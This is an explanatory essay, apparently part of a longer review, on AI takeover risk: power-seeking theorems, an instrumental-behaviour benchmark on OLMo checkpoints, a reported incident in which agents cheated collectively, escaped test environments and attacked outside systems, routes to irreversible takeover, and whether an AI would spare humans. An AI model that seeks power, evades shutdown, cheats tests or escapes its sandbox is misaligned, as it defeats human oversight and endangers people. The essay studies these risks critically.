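The same fraction appears without any random draw. Four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A room gets the 10 in eighteen of these, or three quarters, and shutdown gets it in the other six. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements of this kind in their proof. Suppose that relabelling one option's end states turns them into part of another option's end states. Then, under some technical conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the larger option as favour the smaller. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to kill the player if they go left, most reward functions favour going right, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

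Power here means roughly the best reward an agent could obtain from its position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the shut-down AI has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The AI with three rooms ahead of it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even though the AI has gained no money, weapons or influence over anyone.

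The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a finite world that they can fully observe. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent doesn't prefer earlier rewards to later ones, and that shutdown is a single end state. The proof counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to pick good ones. Most importantly, they prove a result about shutdown but only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

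### Is the argument strong enough to predict catastrophe?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that if the agent must choose between two actions and will have nothing to decide afterwards, its desires are equally likely to favour either action.

Biases do appear in more complicated choices, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of several outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a certain outcome can be extremely good by the agent's standards and is therefore more often the best of several options. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and one towards actions that leave more choices for later, as in the example with the rooms. He finds none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such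 as acquiring resources.

These biases are tendencies, not guarantees. Gallow proves that when an agent chooses among three actions that share no possible outcomes, even the least favoured action has at least a one-in-four chance of being chosen. He concludes that the biases support, weakly at best, the step from convergence to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

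Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to the possible outcomes. Money or energy might extend this range in every direction, letting the agent do at least slightly better at whatever it wanted. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is practically certain to choose this kind of power when doing so has no downside, and that it would also accept a small enough risk to get it. He admits that it is somewhat idealised to assume that real resources help with every possible goal.

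The argument may yield no prediction when a choice involves trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose ten outcomes are possible and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster would choose the first, while an agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes would choose the second, because the first would give it just an 11% chance. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

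Both agents would want absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and would find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world. It is much less informative about an AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength, because a bid for power would be risky and use up resources. He adds that a bias towards seeking power can be worrying without being a guarantee, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has complete power over the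 order.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a sound version of the instrumental convergence thesis would not be enough to support the case for catastrophe. Power could be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. The case also needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He finds no existing argument that establishes this. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, and have some sympathy with it.

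A paperclip maximiser has no such scruples and would take everything if it safely could. Thorstad replies that people who expect an AI this badly misaligned need to say why. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to overthrow humanity. He thinks the known cases of mistaken goals mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests, and that language models understand too much about morality to make comparable mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons.

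A model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of how it would act. The late o3 snapshot, for example, broke its promises. But Thorstad is right that a model that cheats is very different from one that would sacrifice humanity for its goal.

He also raises three objections to the use of Turner's theorem. First, resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a dangerous AI, but not why the AI would be dangerous. Second, the counting is easy to manipulate. If the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of ten states in which the AI harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave, and there are three rooms on the other side, then ten of the thirteen end states are in Dreamland. The best end state is therefore in Dreamland for 77% of random goals. Defenders could answer that a sensible AI would regard all ten states as much the same, but then they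 could no longer draw conclusions from the number of states. Third, most rearrangements of a person's values would be terrible, because there are many ways to harm an old lady and few ways to help her across the road, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to rob her.

The last two objections are strong reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They weaken Bostrom's argument less, because it does not depend on drawing goals at random. Dreamland has many rooms but no paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser would stay out of it and look for steel instead. It remains an open question whether training will produce an AI whose goal is unlimited, concerns the outside world and outweighs everything else it values, and no theorem about random goals can settle it.

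### Measurements in real models

If pursuing goals encourages these behaviours, they might become more common as developers train a model to achieve results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

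The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from a test called InstrumentalEval. The test's six categories include evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and strategically appearing aligned. In one task, the model manages a small team whose project is delayed because a member has fallen ill. It has to report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail, so it has a reason to hide the delay. GPT-4o scored each response between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

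| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour (of 76) | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
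| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%, but most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly due to chance, since the rates shortly before and after it were much lower and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The later decline is more convincing because it continued over many steps. The rate for a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only two copies of it.

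Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks sums gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. The decline therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model to run a company for a year. The test also measures what a model writes about imaginary situations, and a model might stop writing about a strategy without losing the ability or inclination to use it. The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so they could have missed the plans of copies that reasoned at greater length. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 69% of responses, but on only 55% at the peak.

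An incident at OpenAI gives a very different picture. During an evaluation on a benchmark called ExploitGym, the company's AI agents received tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of their test environments, and some attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to get better internet access without a specific plan for it. Their written reasoning described such access as a "generic capability that might be helpful for the collective".

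The agents had a narrow task but gathered general-purpose resources that nobody had told them to want, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. This was an accident, not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs or which part of training caused it. The agents also did not put their own survival first. Some gave up their own environments to pass information to others, which fits Bostrom's argument that software agents with a common goal care more about the goal than about any one copy.

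## What would make the takeover irreversible

People could investigate the OpenAI agents' break-out because they still controlled the computers the agents ran on. A takeover would be far worse if nobody could undo it. The usual term for this is lock-in, a state of the world that lasts for a very long time and that nobody can reverse. Whether a takeover would end in lock-in depends partly on how the AIs gained control and partly on how well they could keep it.

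### One system pulls ahead

In the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous, a single AI becomes so capable that nobody can stop it, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. MIRI gives several reasons to expect an AI to get that far ahead. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many processors, whereas a much larger human brain would make childbirth or walking harder. An AI could also redesign itself, and each improvement might make it better at finding the next, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. In the board game Go, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year.

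The size of the leading AI's advantage depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both double in capability at the same steady rate. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes a year, but 2^26, or about 67 million, times as capable if it takes a week. Progress in Go is a poor guide to which rate is more realistic, because a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days but can't speed up the construction of a factory in the same way.

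An AI takeover would become irreversible once the AI could carry on even if every human turned against it. Besides outwitting everybody, it would need to keep its power stations running and replace its worn-out chips without human workers. If it defeated every government but still depended on engineers, the engineers could refuse to work.

People might not notice that moment, because an AI that cooperated only while it was weak could behave well right up to it. The first obvious sign of trouble could then come too late to stop the takeover.

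### Many systems act together

AIs could take over together even if none of them were far ahead of the others. A company may run a million copies of the same model, and if training gave that model an unintended goal, every copy would have it. AIs with different goals could also work together if each expected to get more from a share of the world than from serving people.

Here the point of no return depends on how much the AIs already run. A country could switch off the AIs in one bank and manage with clerks for a month. It could not do the same for all its banks, ports and power grids at once, particularly if the people who used to run them had retired. Once the AIs can keep these systems going by themselves, and people can neither do without the AIs nor replace them, people can no longer force the AIs to do anything.

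People are more likely to notice this route than the first one, because a conspiracy with many members can fail in many ways. A small group might act too early, or one AI might report the others. The OpenAI agents left a message board full of evidence. But a warning helps only if people treat it as a sign of a general problem, and a company might just fix that fault and carry on.

### People hand over control

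In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any AI plotting to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted wages, and because you earned some too. If AIs did all this work more cheaply, the money would go elsewhere, and producers would have less reason to make what people want.

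Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on automated police would have even less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could lose a similar safeguard. Ideologies that ruin their followers have so far tended to die out with them, but such an ideology could survive if AIs kept spreading it.

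Each step towards this future could seem sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that makes every decision wait for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Students stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, which makes the AI more necessary. Fixing one weakness can also create another. If the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can live without employers, but they depend entirely on a state that no longer needs them. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough protection either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

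Nobody knows at what point a gradual loss of control would become irreversible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the process as having no single culprit or defining event, and Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds among the questions that still need research. One possible threshold comes from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Once these companies could meet all their needs among themselves, they would have no commercial reason to keep people alive or content, and a strike or boycott would not affect them.

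People would notice that they had lost their jobs, but they might not recognise this as losing control, because life could be improving at the same time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer and still vote while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AIs can outbid them.

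The argument gives a good reason not to take rising incomes as proof that people are still in charge, but it is less convincing as a forecast. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of this kind all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A financial crash, a war or a popular movement might interrupt that progress and let people take back some of the power they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. The slow route could also end abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2019 that training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they cause sudden breakdowns.

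### Why control could last

Human regimes end because rulers die, heirs want different things, officials defect or enemies invade. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, but Spaniards approved a democratic constitution about three years after his death. To last for millions of years, an AI regime would have to avoid all these causes of change.

For a long time, the claim that advanced AI could make a society permanent had very little support. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in 2021 that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named this possibility, known as lock-in, as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it was backed by no detailed technical report, only some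 informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

Riedel then wrote a fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work humans can. The paper concludes that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

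Bostrom argues that an AI would protect its goal from change, just as a true friend wants to remain a friend. Nobody could therefore count on the AI's regime to reform itself.

A mind that never chooses to change could still change by accident, as people do when they age or suffer brain damage. Software can avoid this because it can exist in many identical copies that check one another. Suppose each bit of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a year, and that once a year the AI compares its copies and restores whatever the majority shows. For an odd number of copies stored far apart, so that they fail independently:

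chance of a lasting error per bit per year ≈ (number of ways to choose a bare majority) × (1/1,000,000)^(size of that majority)

With three copies, the chance that most of them have the same bit wrong is 3 × 10^-12. With nine copies, at least five must be wrong, and there are 126 ways to choose five, so the chance is about 1.3 × 10^-28. A mind that took up ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, could then run for a billion years with about a one-in-a-million chance of a single lasting error. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect them from earthquakes and fires.

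A goal stored in an unchanging file may still shift in practice, because somebody has to apply it to situations its makers never imagined. Judges can come to read a constitution differently even when its wording stays the same. A human government can't consult its founders after they die, but an AI regime could store the original mind along with the rules. Whenever a hard question arose, it could start a fresh copy of that mind, ask what it thinks, and switch it off before its views had time to drift.

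The regime would still need to keep out rivals. If it controlled all military and economic power, it could stop anyone from building a competing AI and watch for attempts more closely than any human police force could. The remaining threats would be natural disasters too large for its backups to survive, alien civilisations and, in the very distant future, a shortage of usable energy.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show that such stability is possible, but not that it is likely. Such an institution needs AIs that reliably pursue the values it gives them, and human developers find it difficult to build AIs that do this. The argument also fits some of the three routes better than others. A single AI with one goal could lock in that goal. After a gradual handover, there might be no single goal to preserve, and the AIs and automated firms could go on competing and changing for ever. Humans could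 still be excluded permanently, because they would have nothing left to bargain with.

### The difference from a war or a plague

A nuclear war or a pandemic could kill more people than some AI takeovers, but the survivors would have a chance to rebuild. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and their numbers had largely recovered by the sixteenth. Suppose a much worse disaster killed 99% of a world population of 8 billion and left 80 million people. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in

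ln(100) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 463 years

At a tenth of that growth rate, it would take about 4,600 years. Either period would be terrible to live through but short compared with the roughly one million years a typical mammal species lasts.

Survivors of a nuclear war or a plague can recover because fallout decays, an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and neither responds to attempts to rebuild. After an AI takeover, the survivors would share the planet with a more capable opponent that already used the land and could respond to anything they tried. Eighty million people would therefore be in a worse position after a takeover than after a plague, even if the AI had not killed anybody.

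A war could also be irreversible if it killed everyone, or if the survivors never regained an industrial economy, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil. People might be able to reverse an AI takeover that happened while the AIs still needed human labour. A failed takeover could even make a later one less likely by persuading governments to act.

### How much could be lost

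If a takeover did last, the AIs would control far more than the Earth. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how many galaxies a civilisation starting here could reach. In its scenario, machines would dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power mining for the next ones, so the work would speed up and take about 31 years. The swarm would then launch probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine able to build copies of itself from an asteroid. In the most demanding of the paper's main designs, launching probes to every galaxy within range would use the energy the swarm collects in six hours.

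The probes could not reach every galaxy that we can see. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so very distant galaxies recede too fast for anything to catch up with them. The number within reach therefore depends heavily on how fast the probes leave:

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
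| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

These are rough estimates for machines that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg checked their designs against known physics and tried to use cautious assumptions, but the launches would take longer with a much heavier replicator. If it weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, they would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket. That is still short compared with journeys lasting billions of years.

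In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. A rough check suggests that this is not too high. If each of the 116 million galaxies within reach at the lowest speed has as many stars as the Milky Way, about 250 billion, there are 2.9 × 10^19 stars. A billion people living around one star for a billion years would amount to 10^18 years of life, so people would need to settle only about one star in 2,900 to reach 10^34.

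By comparison, a population of half a billion on Earth for a million years would live 5 × 10^14 years in total. Bostrom's figure is 2 × 10^19 times larger. If every possible year of life counts equally, almost all the loss from a permanent takeover would be the future years of life it prevented, and the deaths of everyone alive today would be a tiny part of it. Many people reject that way of counting, but they might still care that their grandchildren would have no say in anything.

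An AI takeover would not necessarily leave the galaxies empty. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity may survive, but an AI runs everything according to values that all present humans would consider worthless.

### Would rivals keep one another in check?

Several AIs of similar strength might stop any one of them from taking everything, much as great powers have often combined against a would-be conqueror. This would make the first route less likely. Having several AIs could also help people directly if some of the AIs cared about them, or if people still had something the AIs needed, since each side might offer good terms to win human support.

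Without one of those conditions, a balance of power among AIs protects only the AIs. When European empires divided up Africa, their rivalry did not give Africans a say. Two AIs, one that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples, could avoid a war by agreeing on a border and each filling half of the galaxies. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, which is plausible given the distances, the first division could last indefinitely. On the gradual route, competition drives people to hand over control. Rivalry changes which AIs end up in control and how varied the result is, but it doesn't by itself keep humans in control.

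### Could an AI lose its own goal?

An AI trying to build a smarter successor faces the same problem as its human developers, because the successor may have a different goal. Checking for flipped bits does not help, since the successor is a new design and not a copy. Suppose each generation has a 99.9% chance of passing on its goal correctly. The goal has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations, but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand.

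Even an AI that never replaced itself might learn something that changed what its goal meant. A paperclip maximiser might discover that it had never settled whether a clip too small to hold paper still counts as a paperclip, and its answer could change what it does.

This objection mainly weakens the claim that one particular goal would last for ever. It is less reassuring for people, because there are vastly more ways for a goal to drift from paperclips to something else worthless than from paperclips to human values. The main benefit to people might come earlier, because an AI that doubted whether its successors would share its goal would have a reason not to build them. That could slow an intelligence explosion and give people more time. But an AI that does not age could also wait until it had solved the problem.

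### Is the outcome all or nothing?

The word "existential" suggests that the future will be either saved or ruined. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule similarly divides outcomes into two kinds. Under this rule, anyone who wants to do the most good, impartially considered, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the AI research organisation Forethought, disputes the assumption that makes this rule attractive. The assumption is that nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless, so little matters except reaching one of the good ones. The paper considers three reasons to believe this and finds none strong enough: surviving societies might converge on nearly the best way to live, value might have an upper limit that is easy to approach, or the best uses of resources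 might be so much better than the rest that nothing else counts for much. Different groups may divide up the resources and use them well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere within a range. And anyone unsure which moral theory is right should expect something between the extremes.

In one example from this debate, a world government cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but locks in authoritarian rule that makes the future 5% worse. If the best future has a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, keeping things as they are is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, while the world government is worth 95. Maxipok still favours the world government, because the rule depends only on whether the outcome is OK, not on how good it is.

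Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb at best, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Its defenders can also make the weaker claim that most changes that could become permanent would destroy over 90% of the future's value. If that is true, avoiding catastrophe is still a good first priority, although not the only one. Forethought disputes the view that only catastrophes have lasting effects, arguing that events this century might also lock in values and institutions without a catastrophe.

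A future in which a paperclip maximiser takes everything would be near the bottom of almost any scale of value. How bad a partial takeover would be depends more on how value grows with resources. If AIs took 90% of the galaxies within reach at the highest launch speed, humanity would still have about 413 million. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would say that 90% of the future's value had been lost, while someone who thinks one galaxy is plenty might hardly call it a catastrophe.

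## Whether any humans would be left

AIs that took nearly every galaxy within reach could still leave people alive on one planet. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives three reasons they might not. Killing people could help the takeover succeed, industrial growth could make the Earth unliveable, and the AIs could have goals that concern humans directly.

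An AI has most reason to kill during a takeover if it is only slightly stronger than its opponents. It might release an engineered virus because it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise, whereas a far more capable AI might disarm the world's armies with little bloodshed. Failed attempts would kill people too. If many AIs went rogue at different times, at least one of them would be more likely to gain from mass death. But a massacre would turn people against the AI while it still needed human workers and allies. Greenblatt has pointed out that human coups usually kill a small share of a country's population. This is only partly reassuring, since people who seize a country generally want a population to rule, and an AI with enough robots would not need one.

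Training could give an AI goals about people because so much of what it learns from is about people. An AI that came to want human approval might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which Greenblatt counts as killing them. He expects such goals to cause few of the deaths, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the eight billion people who happen to be alive. Somebody might also pay an AI to harm people as a threat, and the result could be worse than death.

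He estimates that industrial growth contributes more to the danger than either of the other two causes. It could kill everyone even if people posed no threat to the AI and it was indifferent to them.

### How industry could overheat the Earth

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and a planet can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put present human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is about 2.0 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and the planet absorbs 70% of it, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts. The number of times energy use would have to double to match this is

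log₂(1.2 × 10^17 ÷ 2.0 × 10^13) ≈ 12.6

so the thirteenth doubling would take it past the absorbed sunlight.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming that would follow. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, and the Earth's surface now averages about 288 degrees on that scale (15°C). If the extra heat comes from a source such as nuclear fusion, then

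warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

| Doublings from today | Energy use (watts) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 0.01°C |
| 7 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1.5°C |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 11°C |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10^16 | 40°C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 69°C |
| 14 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 112°C |

The formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so the real warming would probably be greater. Most of the damage comes in the last few doublings. After seven doublings, waste heat would have warmed the planet about as much as greenhouse gases have so far. Six more would bring the average temperature to 84°C.

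At human rates of growth, this is a distant problem. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that humanity's energy supply had doubled in the previous 30 years. At that pace, 12.6 doublings would take almost four centuries. They would take 58 years at 15% a year, which Nachtrieb and Smith give as the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. If robots built robots and the whole industry doubled every year, people would have less than 13 years, and would feel they were in an emergency only for the last three or four.

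An AI could avoid overheating the planet. As Balbi and Lingam explain, solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion plants, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. Factories in space would not heat the Earth at all. But if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, their shadow could freeze the Earth unless the AI left a gap for sunlight. In each case the AI would have to make some effort for the sake of the Earth's inhabitants, so their survival could depend on whether it had any reason to.

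### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, considers an AI with no such reason in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The AI could burn living things for energy and collect the sunlight they need. A common objection is that the rest of the solar system has so much more of everything that the AI might as well leave the Earth alone. Soares replies that the AI can take both the Sun and the forests, as long as the forests yield more energy than harvesting them uses.

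Burning all the living matter on Earth, which contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, would release roughly 2 × 10^22 joules. That is about thirty years of present human energy use, which could be useful to an AI that was just starting to build. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 50 microseconds, so once the AI had captured the Sun's output, human bodies would be almost worthless as fuel. People would then be in more danger from the heat and the darkness.

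Soares also argues that an AI would want to remove potential rivals. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everybody than to watch them for ever.

Soares argues that humans keep cows because we don't yet know how to turn a cow's ingredients into something we want more, so he disagrees with people who take comfort from this example. The horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the horses that remain survive mostly because people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them for the same reason, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

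The book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*). Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean this is completely certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an answer on the book's website, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would add that to the warning.

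### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but objected that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain by killing them. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. People spend that share of their own resources on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on being considerate to fictional characters or to gods we doubt exist.

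Greenblatt reaches a similar figure. The main drawback of keeping people alive would be a delay while the AI built shelters and moved everyone into them, or expanded more carefully. He expects the delay to last less than a month and thinks it very unlikely to last more than a year. The delay matters because some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes allow a rough check. Waiting a year would shorten their reach of 13.3 billion light years by about one light year. The region within reach is a sphere, so it loses volume, in percentage terms, three times as fast as it loses radius:

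share lost per year of delay ≈ 3 ÷ (13.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^-10

A year's delay would therefore reduce the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach by about one part in 4.4 billion, or slightly less than one galaxy. A month's delay would reduce them by about one part in 53 billion.

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing people would take very little of the AI's energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he calculates that leaving a gap in the solar collectors wide enough to light the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. For Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, the same share of his wealth was $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't without some reason to. Yudkowsky adds that all human bodies together run on only 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that cared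 about people could save them even if the solar system were small. Both sides therefore agree that people's survival depends on whether the AI would care about them at all.

People probably couldn't survive by working for the AI. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. Human work could also become worth less than the resources needed to keep people alive, just as a horse's work eventually became worth less than its hay.

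Christiano and Greenblatt give other reasons, one of which is that an AI might care a little about the people who made it. Christiano argues that humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and that they care slightly about creatures too weak to reward them. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers train them to be considerate, so he thinks we can't be nearly certain that they would care less than a trillionth as much about us as about everything else.

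The AI might also keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. It could expect to meet aliens who value living humans, and save some to trade with them. It might also worry that its victory was a test. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that kept control of its own AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a simulation, and that the reward would be worth a thousandth of the reachable universe. Kindness would then have an expected value of 10^-9 of the universe, about four times what the AI would lose by a year's delay. Greenblatt has said that about 60% of his confidence that AIs would have a reason to spare people comes from some kind of trade, and the rest from the AIs' own preferences.

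A few writers have addressed future AIs directly, hoping to add to these reasons. *Message to Any Future AI* tries to persuade a paperclip maximiser that it would benefit from using a very small part of its resources to preserve people. *epistle to the successor* argues that an AI that destroyed the biosphere might later want it back, and that recreating it would probably take a lot of resources. The letter adds that recreated humans would be less inclined to trust the AI, though this would matter only if the AI had some use for their trust.

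### Whether slight care would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that actual people would benefit from an AI that cared about them slightly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another answer on their book's website, compares such care to the human wish to preserve nature. Many of us, if we had the power, would preserve nature without the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI might likewise preserve an altered humanity that it preferred. It might decide that every animal counts as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and think that few of the many ways to care slightly about people would give them good lives.

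Christiano thinks this makes helping others sound harder than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they tell you they hate it, you stop and try something else. A superintelligence could ask people whether they wanted to be edited, and would understand the answer. His reply works for an AI that cares about what people want, but not for one that cares about some feature of them, such as their smiles. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that care can take many forms, but this supports a smaller conclusion than theirs. Even clumsy care might be enough to leave people alive, because that requires less understanding than making them happy.

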